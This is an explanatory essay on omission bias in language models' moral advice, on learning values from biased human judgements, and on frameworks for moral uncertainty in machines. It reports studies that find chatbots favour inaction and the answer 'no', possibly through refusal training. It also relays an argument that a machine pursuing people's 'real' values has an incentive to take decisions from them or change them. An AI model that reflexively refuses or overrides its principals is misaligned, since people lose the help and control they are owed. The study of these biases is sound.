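People who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it have a possible defence of answering "no" twice. Suppose *d* is how much better it would be, by the driver's own values, if the deer died quickly. If a quick death would be worse, *d* is negative. Let *c* be the weight that the driver places on not intervening. If the driver says "yes" only when the benefit of intervening is greater than *c*, then:

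- when the friend is waiting, the driver says "yes" if *d* > *c*
- when the friend is about to act, the driver says "yes" if −*d* > *c*
- the driver says "no" both times if *d* is anywhere from −*c* to *c*

Suppose *c*, the weight a driver places on avoiding intervention, is 2. If a quick death is better by 1, the driver answers "no" in both frames. If it is better by 5, the driver chooses a quick death in both. If *c* were zero, the driver would answer "no" twice only if the outcomes were equal in value. Mirrored frames can reveal that *c* is greater than zero, but not that it should be zero. Foot could say that *c* should be above zero, at least when acting means harming someone. Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally better.

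This defence has limits, because a defender still has to say how large *c* should be. In the surgery example, the patient could expect three more years of life with the operation than without it. An adviser that answered "no" to both questions would have to treat intervening as at least as bad as losing those years. That is hard to justify with a rule against harming one person to help another, since the same patient takes the risk and gets the benefit.

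The defence also depends on how the story sets up the default. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, you owe money to a relative who has become rich while you are struggling. In the first frame, you have not started to repay it. In the second, you have scheduled a bank transfer for tomorrow and could still cancel it. If you let the transfer go through, you are completing something you began, so it would be odd to say you merely allowed the repayment. Someone who answers "no" in both frames would break the promise in the first frame and keep it in the second, and the distinction between doing and allowing doesn't obviously explain why.

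The case of the friend with the deer is different because the driver might think it disrespectful to overrule someone who is about to act. The driver would then have a reason not to stop the friend without preferring inaction for its own sake.

### People and language models compared

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in three studies. The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes 13 of these as moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine as conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct.

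In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias than the people did. They preferred inaction whether or not acting broke a moral rule, so obedience to rules can't fully explain the bias. In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than the people.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose to help others about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models also helped about half the time when helping required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. If these averages come from matching versions of the same dilemmas, the models must have recommended inaction in both versions about half the time. The 99.25% figure alone would make them look extremely altruistic.

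The preregistered second study had 474 participants (490 in the preprint). It found the omission bias again and also a yes–no bias, a tendency to favour either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Most of the models favoured "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice.

One of 404 Media's examples shows how to tell the two biases apart. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem, and someone asks whether you leave the call to help. In a mirrored version, you are already with your roommate and the call is about to start. Each situation allows two questions:

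| Situation | Question | Answer if the model prefers inaction | Answer if the model prefers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are on the call | Do you leave the call? | No | No |
| You are on the call | Do you stay on the call? | Yes | No |
| You are with your roommate | Do you leave your roommate? | No | No |
| You are with your roommate | Do you stay with your roommate? | Yes | No |

The questions about staying can separate the two biases, unlike the questions about leaving, where both biases lead to "no". A model may also have both biases, as most of the models in the second study did.

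The third study, also preregistered, had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. The models again showed both biases, and people showed neither. 404 Media reports that changing whether a question asked about acting or not acting shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Because people showed no omission bias on these dilemmas, the models' omission bias here can't be an exaggeration of a human one.

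Cheung and colleagues think chatbot training probably produces both biases. Maier told Dolan that the team had not tested how much the models' advice changes what people do.

### Omission bias in thirteen models

Cheung and colleagues had only 13 pairs of moral dilemmas. Lee and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark, OMIT, to compare more models. They took 680 dilemmas with no obvious right answer from an existing collection, MoralChoice, and had GPT-5 rewrite them as mirrored frames. They told GPT-5 not to write stories in which a boss was about to act, because the tested model might then refuse to interfere out of deference.

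This gave 657 usable pairs. The researchers then instructed GPT-4.1 mini to answer each pair as five philosophers: a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept the 218 pairs for which at least one persona consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite. Because one model played all five personas, their disagreement helps identify difficult cases but doesn't show what philosophers would say.

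The researchers tested eight models, then five more, most of them newer. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" without giving reasons, and they answered the two frames separately:

| Model | "No" twice (omission bias) | "Yes" twice (action bias) | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main test** | | | |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
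| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| **Additional models** | | | |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

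Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" so often that they were frame-consistent slightly less often than the 50% expected from tossing a fair coin for each answer.

The larger model had the lower omission rate in all three families that the researchers could compare. The biggest difference was in Llama 3.1, where the rate was 49.1% with 8 billion parameters and 11.0% with 70 billion. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the models in a family may differ in training as well as size.

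The omission rate can be misleading. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate in the main test, but it also answered "yes" twice far more often than any other model. It gave conflicting answers of either kind in 29% of pairs, compared with about 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose omission rate was nearly three times as high. A hospital that chose the model with the lowest omission rate could end up with one that intervenes too readily.

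These rates come from cases chosen for their difficulty. For the eight models in the main test, the average omission rate was 30% on the selected pairs, about 17% on a random sample of all 657 and about 12% on pairs the researchers had left out. For the five additional models, the average fell from 16.6% on the selected pairs to 7.5% on a random sample. One would expect this if models put some weight on not intervening, since even a small weight can decide a case when the outcomes seem almost equally good.

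A slight preference for the word "no" would have the same effect, and OMIT can't rule this out, because inaction is always the answer "no". It asks the equivalent of whether you leave the call or leave your roommate, and never whether you stay. The table does show how often each model answered "no" overall:

share of "no" answers = (1 + share of "no" twice − share of "yes" twice) ÷ 2

This gives 77% for Gemma 3 12B, 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The GPT-4o figure is consistent with the preprint by Cheung and colleagues, in which GPT-4o was the only model without a tendency to answer "no". Adding the missing questions about staying would show whether Gemma prefers inaction or just the word "no".

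The instruction to answer without reasoning also affects the omission rate. Lee and colleagues found that asking for reasons first could lower or raise it, depending on the prompt. Users who ask a chatbot about a sick relative usually get several paragraphs in reply, so the rates in the table may not match the advice they receive.

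## Learning values from biased human judgements

A language model may favour inaction because people do, and developers who train it on people's judgements have to decide whether to keep that preference. They can't decide from the judgements alone, because a person who places real value on not intervening can give the same answer as one who cares only about outcomes but has an omission bias.

### One percentage, several explanations

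Suppose 73% of raters think a doctor should leave a certain patient untreated. A logistic choice model turns this percentage into a value. It assumes that people usually choose the option they value more, and do so more reliably as the difference grows:

P(inaction) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*v* + *b*))

Here *v* is how much more the raters value inaction than treatment, and *b* is the strength of any bias that pushes them towards inaction. When *v* + *b* is 0, the raters split evenly. When it is 1, 73% choose inaction, and when it is 2, 88% do. The survey therefore establishes that *v* + *b* = 1, but many pairs of numbers add up to 1:

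| Assumed bias (*b*) | Implied value (*v*) | What the raters value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Inaction |
| 1 | 0 | Both options equally |
| 2 | −1 | Treatment |

Asking another million raters would make the 73% more precise but wouldn't show which row is right. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) explains that preference training normally uses this formula with no term for bias. The formula then allows for random mistakes but treats every systematic mistake as a value, which amounts to choosing the top row.

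Mirrored frames, which swap the outcomes of action and inaction, can narrow the possible explanations for raters' choices. Suppose 88% of raters choose inaction when it leads to the outcome they prefer, and 50% choose it when it leads to the other outcome. Let *d* be the weight they give the outcome and *c* their tendency towards inaction, both measured in log-odds. Then *c* + *d* is about 2 and *c* − *d* is 0, so both are about 1. The raters care about the outcome, and they also lean towards inaction whatever it leads to.

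The developer still has to interpret *c*, which someone who shares Philippa Foot's view of harm could call a value and a utilitarian would call a bias.

### Simplicity does not separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't infer people's values from their behaviour just by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any values can explain any behaviour if the planner is strange enough, such as one that ignores the values and simply produces the observed actions.

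Simplicity ought to rule out such explanations, but several absurd ones are very simple:

- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
- The person always does what they value least, and so values the opposite of everything they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The three absurd explanations add only a line or two to that program, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation also produces an explanation of similar length, in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

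They prove this for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably longer, because these must specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of the bias would have to include that difference.

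In their poker example, opposite aims can explain the same action. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that his hand is even better. Her friends could probably tell which is true by watching her play other hands, but they would be relying on assumptions about what people like Alice tend to want.

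Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and conclude that a machine needs some too. Their result applies to a learner that has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity to work from, so it doesn't show that learning values is hopeless, and people routinely work out what others want. But it does mean that developers can't avoid deciding what counts as a value and what counts as a bias by collecting more data or using a more powerful learning method. Asking raters what they value helps only if the developer assumes that raters know what they value and will say so.

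### Modelling the errors or learning them

One response is to build known errors into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which makes people give in to temptations they had planned to resist. In a simple version, a reward that is *t* days away is worth its full value divided by 1 + *t*. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the values are about 3.2 and 3.4, and the same person prefers to wait for the $110.

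Researchers simulated someone who ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the person took a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop. A program that only counted visits would infer a preference for doughnuts. The researchers' program allowed for temptation and gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same visits, 54% agreed. That barely differs from an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply count visits either.

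This approach depends on knowing which errors to look for, and even that may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that when people discount the future non-exponentially, their choices alone do not reveal enough about their values to identify the best course of action for them.

The errors could instead be learned from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents that moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some of the agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A program watched them, inferred what they valued and then planned on their behalf. The researchers scored it by the share of the possible reward that it obtained:

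| How the program explained the agents' behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed they never made mistakes | 67% |
| Assumed their mistakes were random | 80% |
| Learned their errors from tasks where it knew their values | 90% |
| Learned their errors, starting from the assumption that they were nearly rational | 86% |
| Learned their errors with no such starting point | 3% |

The bottom row is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since a program that assumes nothing about how rational people are cannot tell their values from their errors. The two rows above it are more encouraging, but those learning programs planned only approximately, which made them perform much worse. When an agent was biased but did not act randomly, a program that planned exactly did better than both, even though it wrongly assumed the agent had no bias. Shah and colleagues therefore call their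 findings mixed.

A developer could adapt the method that uses known values. Suppose that when two outcomes are plainly equal, 62% of raters choose inaction, which implies a pull toward inaction of about 0.5 in log-odds. If 73% choose inaction in a disputed case, the total is about 1, and subtracting the pull leaves a value of 0.5. This assumes that the pull is an error and equally strong in both cases. The learning programs that Shah and colleagues tested also needed agents to plan the same way across tasks, which the researchers call a strong assumption about real people. Such consistency is doubtful in ethics, where the difference between acting and not acting may matter more when the act would kill someone.

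People may also make fewer errors as they gain experience, so a machine could give more weight to their later choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer the values of someone who is still learning to act well. It proves that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person improves, and that no guarantee is possible in other cases. People who judge moral dilemmas may not improve with experience because, unlike chess players, they rarely find out when they chose badly.

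### How a survey can distort what people value

A survey can also misrepresent people's views by limiting their choices. The Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each question showed two outcomes of a crash and people had to pick one, so they could not say that a pedestrian's sex or social status should make no difference.

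Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when they added an option to treat the two groups equally, most people chose it for features such as these. A forced choice can hide this view. Suppose 80% of people think sex should be irrelevant, 15% would save women first and 5% would save men first. If the 80% pick at random when forced to choose, 55% of the choices will favour women and 45% will favour men. A logistic model would infer a value of 0.2 in favour of saving women, even though 80% of people think sex should be irrelevant.

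The third option, "treat them equally", can also distort the results. It sounds fair and spares people from thinking about who dies, so some may choose it even though they would answer differently if a crash were about to happen. The car would also still need a rule for cases where it must hit someone, although it could choose at random.

Researchers now use people's Moral Machine answers to assess language models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models with people and found that proprietary models, and open models with more than 10 billion parameters, gave answers relatively close to people's. Newer versions of a model were not always closer. A close match means that a model resembles people making forced choices. If those choices don't reflect what people value, a model that matches them more closely could be a worse guide.

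In a 2024 study, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

A large sample doesn't fully correct for inconsistent answers. Suppose 80% of people favour patient A on balance, but everyone has a 15% chance of giving the opposite answer in a survey. The survey will show 71% for A, because more people switch away from the majority than towards it. In the logistic model, the implied value falls from 1.4 to 0.9. Developers would underestimate the strength of people's preferences most in difficult cases, where their answers are least stable.

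A list of people's choices also leaves out how they reached them. Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation for a study published in 2025. The participants gave different weights to the patients' characteristics, used shortcuts to simplify the comparison, changed their minds and sometimes lacked confidence in their decisions.

A model that scores patients by a weighted sum of their attributes can misrepresent such shortcuts. Suppose someone gives the kidney to the younger patient unless the two patients' ages are within five years of each other, in which case they choose whoever has waited longer. A model trained on this person's choices might learn that each year of waiting offsets two years of age. It would then give the kidney to a 60-year-old who has waited 12 years instead of a 40-year-old who has waited one. The person would have chosen the 40-year-old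 without looking at the waiting times. The model's choices may match the person's on nearly every pair in the survey and differ only for unusual patients.

### Which stage of training produces the bias?

Developers who want to remove a bias from a model need to know where it came from. Better judgements should help if the bias came from the raters, but the raters may have little to do with a bias that came from the pretraining text.

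The most direct evidence on omission bias comes from the fourth study by Cheung and colleagues. Dolan reports that they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier concluded that these biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users wanted. The published paper is worded more cautiously and refers to "some evidence".

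The caution is justified, because the comparison covers one family of models, and omission rates vary widely between families. Chatbot training also combines instruction tuning with preference training, so the result doesn't show which one is responsible. It also doesn't show that raters passed on their own moral bias. People in these studies had no yes–no bias that the model could have learned. Raters may instead have preferred careful replies, and developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which could make "no" a more likely answer to unrelated questions. If so, correcting the raters' moral judgements would not remove the bias.

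*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in biases unrelated to morality. One was the certainty effect. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The researchers measured the effect as the increase in how often a model chose the smaller prize when that prize became certain. The pretrained GPT-3 scored 0, a version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one that also had preference training scored 0.67. For Mistral 7B, instruction tuning raised the score from 0.03 to 0.29. Belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, also rose. The results for a third bias were mixed.

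A score near zero can be misleading, because a model that doesn't understand the question and picks at random will choose the smaller prize half the time in both versions and so appear unbiased. Pretrained models often continue a question instead of answering it, so the researchers had to infer their choices by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. Some of the apparent increase in bias may therefore be an increase in the ability to answer. The same doubt applies to the pretrained Llama.

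Three of the four researchers later reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination three times to allow for randomness, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their instruction data. For example, T5 had originally shown a certainty effect after instruction tuning and OLMo had shown the reverse, and most of the retrained models kept the direction seen earlier with the same pretrained model.

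The models separated only loosely into groups. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means no separation, grouping them by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03. The researchers also used a training method that adjusts fewer parameters, which may have limited the effect of the new data, but they found the same pattern in fully trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

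These results are compatible if instruction tuning brings out or strengthens tendencies a model already has from pretraining, which is the later study's explanation. That study did not test preference training, so its results don't rule out Maier's explanation for the omission bias in Llama.

Other studies suggest that instruction tuning can change a model's values considerably. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, during training. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on another set of instructions hardly changed that probability but made the model more supportive of immigration.

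Preference training usually had less effect, because the answers that raters preferred and rejected tended to express similar values. It changed the model more when the researchers built pairs of answers that did differ in values. The effect could still be large with ordinary data, where one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

Reblitz-Richardson compares two models that started from the same pretrained model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes took actions it had judged wrong, while Tulu 3 showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. Because the two share their pretraining, something in the later training, done by Meta for Llama and by the research institute Ai2 for Tulu 3, must account for the difference. The comparison tests whether models act on their judgements, not cognitive bias, but it shows that pretraining does not settle how a model will behave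 in moral situations.

For omission bias in particular, chatbot training is the best-supported likely cause, though the evidence comes from only one model family. A developer could test this by measuring the bias in mirrored frames after each stage of training, if the pretrained model can answer simple questions of the same form.

### Training on corrected judgements

Developers could try to predict the judgements people would make if they knew the facts and were impartial, rather than copy the judgements people actually make. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg proposed this in 2021, with kidney allocation as their main example. They would ask people which features of patients should matter, collect judgements about particular patients, build a model that predicts those judgements, and then correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

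The idea is attractive because most people would want some of these corrections made to their own judgements. A rater who doesn't know how long a transplanted kidney usually lasts would presumably want to be told. A rater who believes in racial equality but tends to favour patients of one race would want the designers to hide the patients' race. These corrections apply standards that the raters already accept.

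Other corrections are harder to justify. Suppose many raters prefer patients with young children. One designer might call this partiality towards parents and remove it, while another might see it as reasonable concern for the children. Raters who give lower priority to heavy drinkers may be prejudiced, or they may believe that people should bear some responsibility for their health. Requiring judgements to be "informed and impartial" doesn't settle these cases, because people disagree about what impartiality requires. Designers also can't observe the corrected judgements. They can give raters more information and ask again, but the result may depend on which facts they present and in what order.

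Horter and colleagues have automated a form of correction. An AI judge estimates the probability *D* that a cognitive bias influenced a rater's choice, and training then gives the choice a weight of

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*k*(θ − *D*))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and *k* is 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02. The judge assesses the answer that the rater chose and not only the question, so a rater who avoids a common trap keeps their influence.

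The researchers tested the method on questions with known right answers, using simulated raters who usually preferred the biased answer, by three to one in the main tests. Models trained with the weights chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without them. This is useful for errors in probability, where the rater's answer can be checked against a textbook.

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers against which to check raters' judgements. If the AI judge treated every preference for inaction as omission bias, it would give almost no weight to raters who think doing harm is worse than allowing it. The trained model would then look less biased because the method had discounted the judgements of people who disagreed. The judge might also share the raters' bias and fail to correct it.

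Dentella and colleagues contrast this with social bias, which developers can reduce by balancing the training data so that it represents groups fairly. Cognitive biases occur throughout ordinary language, and someone has to choose what should replace them. The contrast is slightly overstated, since people also disagree about what counts as fair representation, but a developer who wants to correct omission bias does have to choose how much weight to give inaction.

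Armstrong and Mindermann cite several reasons to doubt that raters would give a stable answer if asked which of their own judgements are mistakes. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choice in a well-known puzzle about risk was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The order of survey questions can also change what people say about their own values. A list of corrections therefore depends on who drew it up, and perhaps on how they were asked.

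A machine that can correct people's judgements could also end up overruling them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine which models people as irrational, and aims to satisfy their "real" values, has an incentive to take decisions away from them. It may even do better by its own measure if it changes people to make their values easier to satisfy.

For kidney allocation, a public body that answers to patients and donors would be better than a developer at deciding which corrections to approve. It could accept factual corrections fairly easily and debate the others one by one, comparing each with the original judgements. For example, removing a pull towards inaction of size 1 would reverse the recommendation wherever acting leads to a better outcome by less than 1, so the body could ask to see those patients' cases before agreeing.

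## Moral uncertainty: acting when ethical theories disagree

Suppose the public body that allocates kidneys has corrected every factual mistake in the raters' judgements. Its members know how long each transplant would last, but still can't decide whether a patient's heavy drinking should count against them. They face moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which ethical theory or principle is correct rather than about the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do, but she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

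People can't always tell whether their uncertainty is empirical or moral. Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. Her doubt may be empirical, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which experiences would make them persons. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before ordering dinner, so they recommend treating both kinds alike.

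One objection is that a moral theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so it makes no sense to assign it a probability. One reply is that the same holds in mathematics. The 1,000th digit of π either is or isn't a 7, but someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if it is.

### Three rules and one trolley

In one version of the trolley problem, an agent can let the trolley hit five people, pull a lever that diverts it towards two, or push a large man in front of it. The values below come from *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020). The credences, or degrees of belief in each theory, are invented. The utilitarian column counts everyone harmed. The deontological column counts only harm the agent causes, with pushing rated much worse than diverting.

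| Option | Utilitarianism (credence 55%) | Deontology (credence 45%) | Credence-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.35 |
| Pull the lever | −2 | −1 | −1.55 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.75 |

An agent that **follows the most credible theory** pushes the man, because it has more credence in utilitarianism. This rule is easy to apply, but its result depends on how the agent divides up the theories. If it split the 55% equally between two versions of utilitarianism that agree about this case, each would have 27.5%. Deontology would then be the most credible theory, and the agent would do nothing.

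**Maximise expected choiceworthiness.** An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a theory. The agent multiplies each theory's value for an option by its credence in the theory and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness of *a* = Σ credence in theory *t* × value of *a* under *t*

This gives the lever 0.55 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) = −1.55, the highest score of the three. Neither theory ranks the lever first, but both rank it well above their worst option. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule as the default, by analogy with maximising expected value when the facts are uncertain.

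**Theories can bargain.** *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its credence, here 55 utilitarians and 45 deontologists. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Without a deal, they expect a 55% chance of pushing and a 45% chance of doing nothing. That lottery is worth −2.8 to the utilitarians and −2.2 to the deontologists. The lever is worth −2 and −1, so both sides gain by voting for it. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates don't know this, so the majority always has a reason to bargain.

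A deal can be harder to reach. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty delegates care only about human welfare and rank the three in that order. Thirty care about pigs but not clams and want the linguine, ten care about all animals and want the curry, and twenty object only to pork. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose curry, since nobody strongly objects to it. But the forty like curry least. They gain nothing by giving up the pie unless others offer them votes on another question. Without a deal, if the twenty vote for curry, the pie wins with 40 votes against 30 each for the linguine and the curry, although sixty delegates think it wrong.

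### When theories use different scales

The averages in the trolley table depend on −1 meaning the same thing in both columns, which neither theory establishes. Suppose the utilitarian values were −10, −20 and −50. A utilitarian would make the same choices, even between gambles. But the averages would become −7.3, −11.45 and −27.5, and the agent would push the man instead of pulling the lever. The parliament would still choose the lever, because its delegates compare options only by their own theory's values.

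MacAskill and colleagues think people can often compare values across moral theories. For example, two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals matter will agree about the value of saving a human life, which gives their theories a common unit.

Other comparisons lead to strange results. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers someone who is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, and who could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, this person should choose the larger population unless they are more than 99.99999999% confident that they should maximise the average.

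MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting for theories with no common unit. This method rescales each theory's values to have the same variance before weighting them by credence. The two columns of the trolley table already have the same variance, about 2.9, so the agent would still pull the lever. Multiplying the utilitarian column by ten would not change the decision. The rescaling gives theories with equal credence equal influence, but it also hides any real difference in how much is at stake under each theory.

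### Theories with extreme stakes

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can let a theory determine the decision even when the decision-maker thinks it is almost certainly false. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone slight harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie has a value of +9.99, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so the rule forbids the lie.

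If Doug also has a little credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die, both options contain an infinite loss and the rule can't rank them. Finite stakes can also cause problems. Suppose a driver has 0.1% credence that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. A journey that kills 2,000 insects would then count as two expected human deaths.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that tiny chances of infinite rewards cause the same problem when only the facts are uncertain, as in Pascal's wager. They admit nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. They suggest that absolutism might only rank options, without measuring how much worse a lie is than a death. Doug could then convert its ranking into limited scores.

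The parliament avoids the problem because a theory doesn't get more delegates when it assigns higher stakes to a decision. But the parliament's decisions may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and the first ranks option A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A machine that faced these choices one at a time could switch from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. Voting once on all future decisions together would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result.

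### Building moral uncertainty into machines

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed designing machines to be uncertain about morality, in response to lasting disagreement among moral philosophers. Ecoffet and Lehman credit Bogosian's paper with the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, but note that it contained no concrete algorithms or experiments. They supplied both, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their agent moved around small grids based on trolley problems, and each ethical theory had its own reward.

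In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and its credence determines how much those votes count. For each theory, a separate program learns to cast the votes in the way that best serves that theory. When the only choice was whether to pull the lever, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track, because both programs used all their votes. When a second trolley followed and the programs had no information about how many people it would threaten, they learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first round.

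Nash voting almost never chose the lever when all three options were available. The lever is a compromise that Newberry and Ord's delegates reach by making a deal, but these programs could only vote against each other.

Under Ecoffet and Lehman's version of variance voting, the agent did pull the lever when the credences were fairly close. But adding an option that isn't best under any theory could change its decision. Suppose the lever would divert the trolley from five people to one, and the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism. Under a simple version of the rule, applied to this one decision, the agent pulls the lever. If it also has a button that would harm a huge number of people, valued at −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, it does nothing unless its credence in utilitarianism is above about 89%. The button widens the range of utilitarian values so much that the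 difference between harming one person and harming five hardly counts.

Removing the button from the list would solve the problem here, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend that solution to more complicated cases. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting method without an element of chance has some defect of this general kind, unless one voter decides everything. The designers also had to write down the value of every outcome under each theory, which is feasible for a grid with one trolley but much harder for a hospital.

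Other researchers have tried to learn these values from data. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki maximised expected choiceworthiness using the outputs of models based on three ethical theories. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) replaces the philosophers' theories with a few groups of people with distinct moral preferences.

### A robot that can't trust its own forecast

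Machines may apply some theories more reliably than others. Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose in *Accounting for Context* that a theory's credence be adjusted to allow for this. They imagine FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. FROBO can deal with the fire in only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that could save dozens of diabetics if the blockade continues. The right room contains an unconscious patient who will die without help.

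FROBO has one deontological rule, to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which favours the room on the right. Its quick utilitarian calculation favours the room on the left because it predicts that the blockade will last. With more computing time, FROBO would have found that the blockade will probably end fairly soon.

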